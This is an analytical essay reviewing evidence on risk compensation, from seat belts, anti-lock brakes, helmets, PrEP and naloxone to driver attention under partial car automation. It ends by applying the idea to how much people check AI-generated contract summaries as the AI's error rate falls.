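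William Evans and John Graham (1991) examined all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. Some states had only "secondary" enforcement, meaning police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. In those states, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

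These increases are smaller than they look, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, put the American totals at roughly 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside. On those figures, an 8% fall inside cars would save 2,800 lives a year, and a 9% rise outside would add 450 deaths, cancelling about a sixth of the gain.

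Cohen and Einav also doubted that the extra deaths outside cars were due to seat belts. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, for example in bad weather. Belt use and deaths can therefore be high in the same places even if belts don't make anyone drive worse. To deal with this, they collected figures on actual belt use in every state from 1983 to 1997 and analysed them in three ways. The table shows the change in deaths per mile driven that goes with a 10% rise in belt use, such as from 50% to 55% of occupants.

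| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Within each state, using only changes in belt use that follow from the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The first row appears to show that seat belts cause deaths, including among the people wearing them. The third row is the most credible, because politics and the legislative calendar largely determined when each state passed its law. It shows a clear benefit for people inside cars and no clear effect on people outside them.

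The estimate for deaths outside cars is imprecise, though, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2%. Even a 2% rise would mean only about 100 extra deaths outside cars, compared with about 465 fewer inside. Some extra danger to pedestrians is therefore possible, but it is very unlikely to have cancelled out the lives saved inside cars.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. They call this a puzzle and doubt that riskier driving explains it, partly because the result disappears in another version of the same model.

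Their main finding was successfully replicated by Anderson and colleagues (2023), who added 22 years of data, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Anderson and colleagues found that laws with this stricter, "primary" enforcement are associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among car occupants.

Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track with and without seat belts. People who drove unbelted first went faster once they buckled up. Janssen (1994) asked Dutch drivers who normally refused to wear belts to put them on for a 105 km motorway route, and they drove faster too. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, one of the go-kart researchers writes that the Dutch drivers also followed other cars more closely and braked later for obstacles. In a follow-up, new belt wearers continued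 to shift toward riskier driving.

When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, however, belt use rose from 16% to 77% and ordinary drivers didn't become more reckless. Researchers measured speeds, following distances, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and stopping at amber lights, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed similarly in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. The Dutch experiment may have exaggerated the usual response, since it selected people who strongly disliked belts and made them think about wearing one.

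### Anti-lock brakes and racing cars

The best evidence for large offsets on ordinary roads comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. A Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet and kept ordinary brakes on otherwise identical cars. Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared the two groups over several years. This avoids a common problem in studies of safety equipment, which is that people who buy it may already be unusually careful.

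The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, braked extremely hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the accident rate and the severity of accidents were the same in both groups, although the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads.

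This comes close to showing a full offset. The drivers' behaviour changed in the expected direction, and the expected reduction in accidents didn't appear. But there is no firm estimate of how many accidents the brakes should have prevented. If they would have prevented very few, the drivers had little safety gain to offset. Taxi drivers also have an unusually strong reason to use better brakes to save time.

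Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes drove an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. This is a clear change in behaviour, but it does not by itself show any effect on injuries.

When a safety feature doesn't reduce crashes, it is hard to tell whether drivers took more risks. Using crash data from five American states, Evans and Gerrish (1996) estimated that on wet roads, a car with anti-lock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Overall, the number of such crashes barely changed. This could have happened without drivers becoming more reckless, because a car that stops in a shorter distance is harder for a car behind with ordinary brakes to avoid. Evans and Gerrish also found that on dry roads,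 cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front of them, which looks more like risk-taking.

Peltzman's study found that harm shifted towards bystanders, but Farmer and colleagues (1997) found the opposite when they compared General Motors cars from before and after anti-lock brakes became standard. The newer cars killed fewer pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, but had 24% more crashes that were fatal to their own occupants. Early American studies of anti-lock brakes also found increases in several kinds of single-car crash, but when Hertz repeated the work in 2000, only the increase in rollovers was still statistically clear.

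Racing is an even clearer case of compensation, with a better outcome. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010), quoted by Econlib, found that after a head-and-neck restraint became compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared while the number of accidents per race rose. The extra accidents offset little of the restraint's protection against serious injury to drivers, though accident counts alone would suggest that it had failed. The extra crashes still cost money and can endanger spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the restraint.

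### Helmets, masks and medicines

Bicycle helmets could affect how drivers behave as well as how cyclists do. Ian Walker, a British psychologist, measured about 2,500 vehicles as they overtook him on his bicycle. The average gap was 1.2 to 1.3 metres, and vehicles passed about 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet. Jake Olivier later reanalysed the data and argued that the difference didn't matter for safety because the gaps were still over a metre, but Walker disagreed. Neither analysis measured injuries, so we can't tell from them whether the closer passes cause more harm than helmets prevent.

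In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on tests of risk-taking, even though they were told the helmet was just a mount and nothing in the tests could injure their heads. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety. That would differ from the economic explanation, in which people take a particular risk because it has become less dangerous. The study also did not measure whether wearing a helmet leads to more crashes.

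Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) found that regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without their helmets, while people who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed with or without one. Giving helmets to new users may therefore not make them ride faster, even if regular wearers slow down without theirs.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and only two supported it, both from the same research group. On injuries, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that cyclists had benefited from helmets, with limited evidence of any negative effects. So the evidence that helmets lead people to take more risks is mixed at best, and the evidence on harm is fairly reassuring.

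In 2020, the World Health Organization warned that wearing masks against COVID-19 could create a false sense of security and make people less careful about keeping their distance. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people do stand closer to someone wearing a mask, but it describes the compensation as "at best partial". If a mask blocks much of the virus, standing slightly closer cancels only part of the protection. But distance is a measure of behaviour, and how many extra infections standing closer causes depends on the mask, the room and how long people talk.

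Researchers have measured the final harm, HIV infection, in a randomised trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some people feared that PrEP users would stop using condoms. In the PROUD trial, McCormack and colleagues (2016) gave PrEP to 544 men in England, half of them immediately and half after a year. The men knew whether they were taking the drug, so they could change their behaviour in response. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group. Some men on PrEP seemed to take more sexual risks, but other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups.

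The trial shows that any offset from changes in behaviour was far below 100% for HIV, but not how much more PrEP might have achieved without those changes. Condoms also prevent other infections that PrEP doesn't, so a large enough fall in condom use could still increase those infections.

The evidence on naloxone is less settled. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and most American states have passed laws that make it easier for the public to get. Some people feared that drug users would take more opioids if an overdose became less likely to kill them. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) compared states before and after they passed these laws and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no fall in deaths. Rees and colleagues (2017) used a similar approach and found that the laws were associated with 9–11% fewer opioid deaths and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

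The rise in emergency visits is weak evidence that people used more drugs. Someone revived by naloxone may well go to the hospital, when they might otherwise have died at home without reaching it. The laws also came into force while fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading unevenly across the country. Deaths are the better measure of harm, but the two studies disagree on them.

### Why the findings conflict

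Much of the disagreement comes from self-selection. Careful people are more likely to wear seat belts and helmets, which can make the equipment look more protective than it is. People also protect themselves when they expect danger, which can make the equipment look less protective than it is, as in the first row of Cohen and Einav's table.

Maheshri and Winston also point out that police reports include only drivers who have crashed. If belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but belted drivers crash 20% more often, then deaths per crash fall by 50% while deaths per driver fall by only 40% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). A researcher who sees only crashes would miss the offset entirely. Comparing a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car doesn't help, since both were in a crash that the driver's behaviour may have caused.

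Maheshri and Winston use seat belts to show how large the bias can be when studies ignore behaviour. Studies based on crash tests or police reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40–60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10%. Maheshri and Winston consider the lower figure more plausible and attribute most of the gap to this bias.

That comparison is misleading because the higher figure measures the benefit to a person who puts on a belt, while the lower one measures the effect of a law, which changes the behaviour of only some people. Cohen and Einav report that average belt use was 30% without a law, and that a law with primary enforcement added about 22 percentage points. If belts cut each wearer's risk by 45%, raising belt use from 30% to 52% should reduce deaths by about 11% even if nobody drives differently. Anderson and colleagues' 5–9% would then imply an offset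 of roughly 20–55%. Even this may be too high, because people who obey a new belt law are probably more careful than those who ignore it, so the law would have fewer deaths to prevent among them.

If the expected gain is set too high, the formula can also show an offset when behaviour hasn't changed. The American government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising seat belt use from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimate about 1,500–3,000. The formula counts this shortfall as an offset of 46–73%, but Cohen and Einav trace it to the figures on belt use behind the government's estimate, and they found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

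Researchers also have to use weak proxies for risk-taking. Pedestrian deaths depend on how much people walk as well as on how drivers behave, and Cohen and Einav had no data on walking. Hoffer and Millner (1992) used insurance claims to study airbags. They found that injury claims rose, relative to other cars, for 16 of 21 models after airbags became standard. This could mean that people drove more aggressively, but an inflating airbag can also cause minor injuries that lead to claims. In later work covering more years, the increase appeared in only some of them.

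A short study can also make a temporary safety gain look permanent. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, road deaths fell sharply, then rose to their old level within a year or two. Insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal in about six weeks.

Wilde's supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right as evidence for risk homeostasis. The initial fall in deaths does support compensation, since drivers who expected more danger took more care. The later return to normal is weaker evidence for homeostasis. Once people had got used to driving on the right, the roads were about as dangerous as before the switch, so almost any theory would predict deaths returning to about their old level.

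### Where people compensate most

Hedlund set out four conditions that make compensation more likely, which Vrolix summarises:

- *Visibility.* People notice the safety measure.
- *Effect.* The measure changes how the activity feels, how easy it is or how risky it seems.
- *Motivation.* People have something to gain from behaving differently.
- *Control.* They are free to do so.

The Munich taxi drivers met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, the brakes made fast driving easier to manage, faster trips were worth money, and nobody in the car was likely to stop them. Racing drivers care even more about speed. At the other extreme, *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example of a shatterproof windscreen, which drivers hardly notice and which gives them no reason to drive faster.

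Drivers notice a seat belt at first, but wearing it becomes a habit after a few weeks, and it doesn't make the car easier to drive fast. This may be why the go-kart drivers sped up when they put one on and the drivers in Newfoundland didn't. The economist David Henderson describes the reverse on Econlib. When his daughter wanted to unbuckle her belt briefly to get a book from the back of the car, he slowed down from about 65–70 mph to 55 mph until she was done. He was fully aware of the change in protection, and slowing down for a few minutes barely delayed him.

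Other researchers have added that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers get feedback from brakes every time they use them, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. The NASCAR restraint doesn't fit this rule, since it protects drivers only once an accident has begun. The rewards for racing hard may be large enough to outweigh the lack of feedback.

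Hedlund calls his four conditions a "compensation index", but they don't yield a number. They are more useful for predicting the effects of a measure, including in AI, than for explaining them afterwards, when it is easy to account for any result by deciding that one condition was weak. An update that makes a chatbot's summaries visibly more accurate meets all four conditions for the contract importer. She sees fewer errors, checking begins to feel pointless, skipping it saves her time, and nobody makes her check. A filter against dangerous requests that she would never make meets hardly any of them. If her company requires a second person to read every contract, she loses some control, although the second reader may get careless too.

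### How large offsets are, and how people use the idea

Vrolix's review stresses that the amount of compensation varies from one measure to another. For seat belts, the better estimates are compatible with anything from no offset to an offset of about half the expected gain. Crandall and Graham's results for the whole set of car standards also point to a partial offset. For anti-lock brakes in cars, several studies found little or no overall safety gain, which would put the offset near 100%. Claims of offsets above 100% mostly rest on particular kinds of accident or on differences that could be due to chance.

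These estimates are strong evidence against Wilde's prediction that harm always returns to its old level, at least for seat belts. William Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis for this reason, even though they found extra deaths among cyclists and pedestrians. The go-kart researcher writing in ISHN believes from personal experience and the research literature that compensation is real, but he says it doesn't cancel the benefits of protection. He gives the example of football players, who take more risks in their gear but still get hurt far less than they would without it.

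Many public health researchers think the idea of risk compensation has done more damage than the behaviour it describes. Opponents of train safety equipment used a version of it in the nineteenth century. According to a National Academies report, critics used it to challenge car standards, belt laws and motorcycle helmet laws despite overwhelming evidence that these prevented injuries. FEE's *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017), a commentary from a free-market foundation, used a version of the spiked steering wheel thought experiment and suggested that compulsory face masks on helmets may have increased neck and brain injuries.

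In medicine, *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) argues for dropping the concept of risk compensation from debates about HIV prevention. It points out that researchers often confuse risk compensation with disinhibition, in which someone loses restraint, for instance when drunk, and stops caring about the risk. It also traces the idea to Peltzman's study, whose results it calls erroneous. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued more broadly in the *BMJ* in 2020 that belief in risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because the belief could delay useful measures such as masks.

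The critics are right that a plausible story about reckless users doesn't justify withholding protection. If a measure would prevent 100 deaths with no change in behavior, and riskier behavior offsets 40% of that benefit, the measure still prevents 60 deaths. Their argument is weaker against measuring the offset, because even a partial offset can change which measure is best.

Maheshri and Winston argue that American states made the opposite mistake, with inflated estimates leading them to make seat belts compulsory too early. Nearly two-thirds of the public opposed such laws in a 1984 Gallup poll, and many drivers found belts a nuisance. Their argument concerns costs and benefits and doesn't depend on belts being useless. Cohen and Einav estimate that each extra percentage point of belt use saves about 136 lives a year, a figure Maheshri and Winston consider credible.

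## Do drivers pay less attention as car automation becomes familiar?

A car with partial automation steers, holds its speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise all work this way and count as Level 2 on the industry's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but leaves the steering to the driver, is Level 1.

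Researchers have studied drivers supervising car automation for longer than any other case of ordinary people overseeing a machine that improves in steps. The driver's job is much like that of the importer who checks AI summaries, because the machine's work is nearly always right and checking it is dull. Carmakers also update the software in cars already on the road, so a driver may be supervising a different system from the one she learned to trust.

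### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and MIT's AgeLab lent camera-equipped cars to volunteers around Boston, who drove them for four weeks as they would their own. In the first study, ten people had a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, and ten had a Range Rover Evoque with cruise control only. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), people were about as attentive with the automation as without it when they first got the cars. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were much more likely to be handling electronics or to have both hands off the wheel.

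IIHS later found errors in how its analysts had coded the Volvo video. It recoded all of it and left the Range Rover data out of the final paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021). On the corrected figures, Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. IIHS also says they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, but a later analysis of the same group suggests that 17 is the comparison with manual driving and that the increase over the month was nearer tenfold. Hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

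That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), brought the number of Volvo drivers to 29. Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the analysis split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering working in places where it used to drop out. Group C drove after the second as well, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent on distractions such as phones, the car's controls, eating and grooming.

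| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction then more than tripled, which is consistent with automation complacency. Group C doesn't fit this pattern, since its nine drivers were distracted almost a third of the time from the start. The often-quoted finding that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time applies only to group C.

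The increases in groups A and B are also based on very little driving. In the video that Reagan and colleagues analysed, group B's drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 2.4 hours in the first two weeks and 0.6 hours in the last two, so the 24.7% in the table is about nine minutes of distraction. Some drivers also seem to have tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it, so the later figures would come from people who trusted it more.

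Drivers in group C averaged about two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks (18 hours in total), compared with about ten minutes each in group A. If attention declines with hours of use, group C may have got through the cautious stage within days. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt to it sooner.

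The updates may not explain why group C, which had the best steering and the strictest warnings, was also the most distracted. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, from people who drove a lot on highways, and its training put more emphasis on the benefits of the automation. Reagan told IIHS (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024) that the team couldn't say for sure whether the software explained the differences between groups.

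Some of the behaviour looks more like a decision than a lapse of attention. Late in the month, group B's drivers used electronics less than before and almost never took both hands off the wheel, but while using Pilot Assist they spent 24% of the time on activities such as eating and grooming. They may have decided that these activities were safe enough but that using electronics was not. This would be closer to risk compensation than to complacency, though none of these studies told drivers about a safety improvement to see how they would respond.

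Adaptive cruise control on its own had different effects in different cars. In the original announcement, Volvo drivers using it were less likely to be disengaged than when driving manually, and this changed little over the month. Range Rover drivers using it were more likely to look at or pick up a phone, especially as they got used to it, but they didn't text more. One possible reason is that the Volvo drivers could switch to Pilot Assist when they wanted to relax, while the Range Rover drivers had only cruise control. The larger Volvo study also had mixed results. Group A was less distracted with cruise control than when driving manually, while group B was more distracted with it in the second half of the month.

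### Does stricter monitoring restore attention?

Most partial automation systems monitor drivers and warn them when they show signs of inattention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The participants drove a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

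At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen to prompt the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it played sounds. Eventually it slowed the car down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and when they had to respond. In the seconds around an initial reminder, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one, and they looked away from the road more. Once a reminder ended, they let go of the wheel again about a second sooner.

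The reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the screen where it appeared. Drivers were looking at the road 77% of the time just before an initial reminder, 56% during it, and 74% afterwards. About half of these reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't pushing hard enough for the sensor to detect it.

Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only around the warnings, so their data don't cover how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

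The harshest penalty seems to have had some effect, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this is mostly evidence about how that driver learned.

The Volvo drivers also responded to what the car measured. Late in the month, drivers in group C, whose cars gave more insistent hands-on-wheel warnings, took both hands off the wheel for an average of 3.8 seconds at a time, compared with 11.1 seconds in group A. But they were still distracted a third of the time. Such warnings can change what drivers do with their hands without making them watch the road, just as a user can click through a permission prompt without reading it.

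A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention, but it can still miss a lot of inattention. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free system with a camera on the driver, hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, found that neither the car nor the driver braked or steered before either impact. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen system and kept looking away from the road, but each brief look ahead reset the timer for the distraction warning. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, was probably using a phone and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

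The investigators concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The three people killed were the drivers of the stationary cars, while the Ford drivers had only minor injuries. As with Peltzman's pedestrians, counting only harm to the person using the system would miss most of the damage. Ford has since updated BlueCruise, but the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

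Another approach, used in some systems, is to keep drivers involved by letting them steer a little without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed this were 40–48% less likely to expect to stay hands-free at moments most drivers would find unnerving. This is weaker evidence than the video studies because people were only saying what they would do, and the cars differed in other ways.

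Stricter warnings can therefore change behaviour quickly, but there is not yet good evidence that they restore attention to the level of manual driving. Researchers could test this directly by giving identical cars different levels of camera monitoring and recording where drivers look throughout each trip.

### Did crashes fall?

Features that step in only when a crash is likely have a much better safety record. The main example is automatic emergency braking. A partnership of US regulators and carmakers linked vehicle records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states (summarised in MITRE, 2025). Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

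These figures already include any change in how people drove. To calculate how much of the brakes' benefit that change offset, we would also need to know how many crashes the brakes would have prevented if behaviour had not changed. If engineers had expected a 60% reduction, for example, the offset would be about 18%. The number of crashes of this kind fell by half, so any change in driving did not offset the full benefit for these crashes.

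Insurance data from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) suggest that drivers did not, on a large scale, take more risks that led to other kinds of crash. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that BMWs with collision warnings and automatic braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 7% fewer for damage to the BMW itself. Drivers may not respond to automatic braking by taking more risks, since, unlike anti-lock brakes, it does nothing noticeable on most trips.

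Cicchino also tested whether partial automation prevents more crashes than automatic braking and lane departure prevention already do. She compared police-reported crash rates for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs, with and without partial automation, on the fast roads where drivers mostly use it. Nissans with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 26% less often than those with automatic braking alone, and crashed after drifting out of their lane 25% less often than those with only lane departure prevention.

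On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system, the same Nissans had 43% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead and 31% fewer lane departures. The difference was larger on these roads than on faster ones, so partial automation can't explain it. Buyers who paid for the option may have been more careful drivers, and their cars may have had better headlights, since the gap in lane departures was also larger in the dark.

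Partial automation had no statistically clear effect on lane departures in BMWs. HLDI reported in an early bulletin that Nissan's system appeared to be preventing crashes, but its later analysis found no reduction in crashes beyond that from automatic braking. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

These studies could easily miss a sizeable effect in either direction, so they don't show that partial automation is harmless. In one trial that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8–20% of their miles on motorways and similar roads. If drivers used such a system for 10% of those miles, halving the crash rate while it was on would reduce their total crashes on those roads by about 5%, and doubling the rate would increase them by about 10%. The BMW result is compatible with anything from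 a 32% fall in lane departures to a 17% rise, which is too wide a range to detect either change. The systems Cicchino studied were also early designs.

### An offset, or no gain to offset?

If partial automation doesn't reduce crashes, driver distraction may have offset its safety benefit, or there may have been no benefit to offset. For example, automation might prevent a fifth of motorway crashes if drivers stayed as attentive as before, but distraction might cause just as many new ones, an offset of 100%. Crashes would also stay level if automation prevented only those that automatic braking would have prevented anyway, and drivers looked away only when it did no harm.

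Reports about these systems often don't distinguish between a system that adds no safety and one whose safety benefit is offset by drivers' overreliance. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, writes that the systems don't improve safety because people rely on them too much, which implies that they would if people relied on them less. The NTSB more cautiously reports that it is uncertain whether automated lane keeping adds any safety beyond collision warnings and automatic braking.

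Partial automation may add little safety beyond automatic braking and lane departure prevention, because it uses similar sensors, and so tends to have the same blind spots, and targets many of the same crashes. However, drivers using adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps, and in a study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less common with General Motors' partial automation on than in manual driving. This suggests that the systems could prevent some dangerous situations from arising.

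The Volvo and Tesla studies measured attention, not crashes, so they can't show whether the automation makes driving safer overall. That depends on whether its help outweighs the extra distraction it encourages. A driver who eats while Pilot Assist steers may well be safer than one who eats while steering manually. Reagan and colleagues think this should be true, other things equal, but say that nobody has demonstrated it.

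The experiment with different levels of monitoring could also help here if it added a group of cars with automatic braking but no partial automation. If the closely monitored drivers crashed less than this group, partial automation would have a safety benefit. If the loosely monitored drivers got less of that benefit, the difference would be the amount offset by inattention. If the closely monitored drivers did no better than the group without partial automation, the simplest explanation would be that the system adds no safety. The trial would need a very large number of cars because crashes are rare, and it would underestimate the offset if even strict monitoring left drivers somewhat distracted.

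### Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel

Tesla now monitors drivers more closely than it did during the IIHS study. In 2023 it recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars now track the driver's eyes and head as well as steering. Some drivers deliberately get around this monitoring. Over the same period, Tesla has given drivers more reason to relax, because its Full Self-Driving system can change lanes and obey traffic signals, although it still requires constant supervision.

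In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary what the government was doing about drivers who sleep while driver-assistance systems are on. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared asleep or otherwise inattentive, 17 of them from 2026. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

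That is close to a first-hand description of risk compensation, but it is one person's explanation. The videos show that people can sleep in these cars without the monitoring stopping them in time, but not how common this is. The larger number of videos in 2026 could be due to more cars having the system or more people posting videos.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message in which the car encourages a drowsy driver to "stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). The system depends on the driver to supervise it well, and a drowsy driver is a poor supervisor, although the software might well steer better than that driver would.

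Tesla says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

NHTSA has two large investigations open into Full Self-Driving, but both are mainly about how the software drives. One covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system recognises poor visibility and warns drivers about it. The other covers 2.9 million and concerns traffic violations and crashes. The agency also has three investigations into BlueCruise and has said it will review the NTSB's recommendations, which include federal standards for driver monitoring. The Dutch regulator approved Full Self-Driving in April 2026 on the condition that drivers first complete a tutorial and pass a quiz. A quiz can correct mistaken ideas about what the system can do, but it probably does less to keep drivers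 attentive after months of uneventful driving.

Crash reports can't yet show whether Tesla drivers are becoming more or less safe. A 2021 order requires carmakers to tell NHTSA about crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla reported 135 such crashes for March 2026 and 236 for July, a 75% increase and its highest monthly total so far (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). But if drivers also used the systems for 75% more miles, the crash rate stayed the same, and if use grew faster, the rate fell. The count also includes crashes that the system did nothing to cause.

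Total crashes matter to everyone else on the road, even if each mile is getting safer. Researchers would need to compare crashes per mile between software versions to find out whether better software is making driving safer. But Tesla redacted the software version in its reports on July's four fatal crashes.

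## Do people check AI answers less when they trust the AI?

Checking takes time, so people who trust an AI more have a reason to check it less. This can be reasonable, depending partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an importer loses $1,000 if she misses an error in a contract summary, and a check takes $10 worth of her time and catches half of all errors. If 5% of summaries contain an error, she loses an average of $50 per summary without checking. With checking, she loses $25 to errors and $10 in time, for a total of $35, so she should check.

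Then an update cuts the error rate to 1%. Without checking, she now loses $10 per summary to errors. Checking would save her $5 of that but cost $10, so she should stop checking.

Her loss from errors has fallen from $25 to $10, but it would have fallen to $5 if she had kept checking. She has given up $5 of an expected $20 gain, an offset of 25%. She is still much better off, because her total cost has fallen from $35 to $10.

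### When is less checking a mistake?

In this example, checking pays when the error rate is above 2%. Near that threshold, even someone who makes no mistakes can have a very large offset. Suppose the error rate falls from 3% to 1.9%. At 3%, the importer checked and lost $15 per summary to errors. At 1.9%, she stops checking and loses $19, when she would have lost only $9.50 if she had kept checking. The offset is about 173%, but her total cost, including checking, falls from $25 to $19.

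A large offset therefore doesn't prove over-reliance, which means skipping checks that are worth making. The importer would be over-relying if she stopped checking at a 5% error rate and paid $50 instead of $35. Who pays for the errors also matters. If a client bears nine-tenths of each loss, the importer saves money by skipping checks whenever the error rate is below 20%. This is moral hazard, and she may be doing it even though she judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

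It's also hard to know when the error rate has fallen far enough. Because her checks catch only half of the errors, the importer would need about 300 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. A few weeks without finding an error probably won't be enough. The threshold depends on the task. If an error in an AI-drafted contract costs her $10,000, she should keep checking until the error rate is below 0.2%.

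Checking is a matter of degree, since people can read quickly or slowly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models it as a search for an error that a worker continues until looking longer isn't worth the time. With a less reliable AI, the worker searches longer but stops at the same level of remaining risk. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if nobody finds it. The worker then misses an error in about 0.85% of documents, whether the AI makes errors in 10% of them or 2%.

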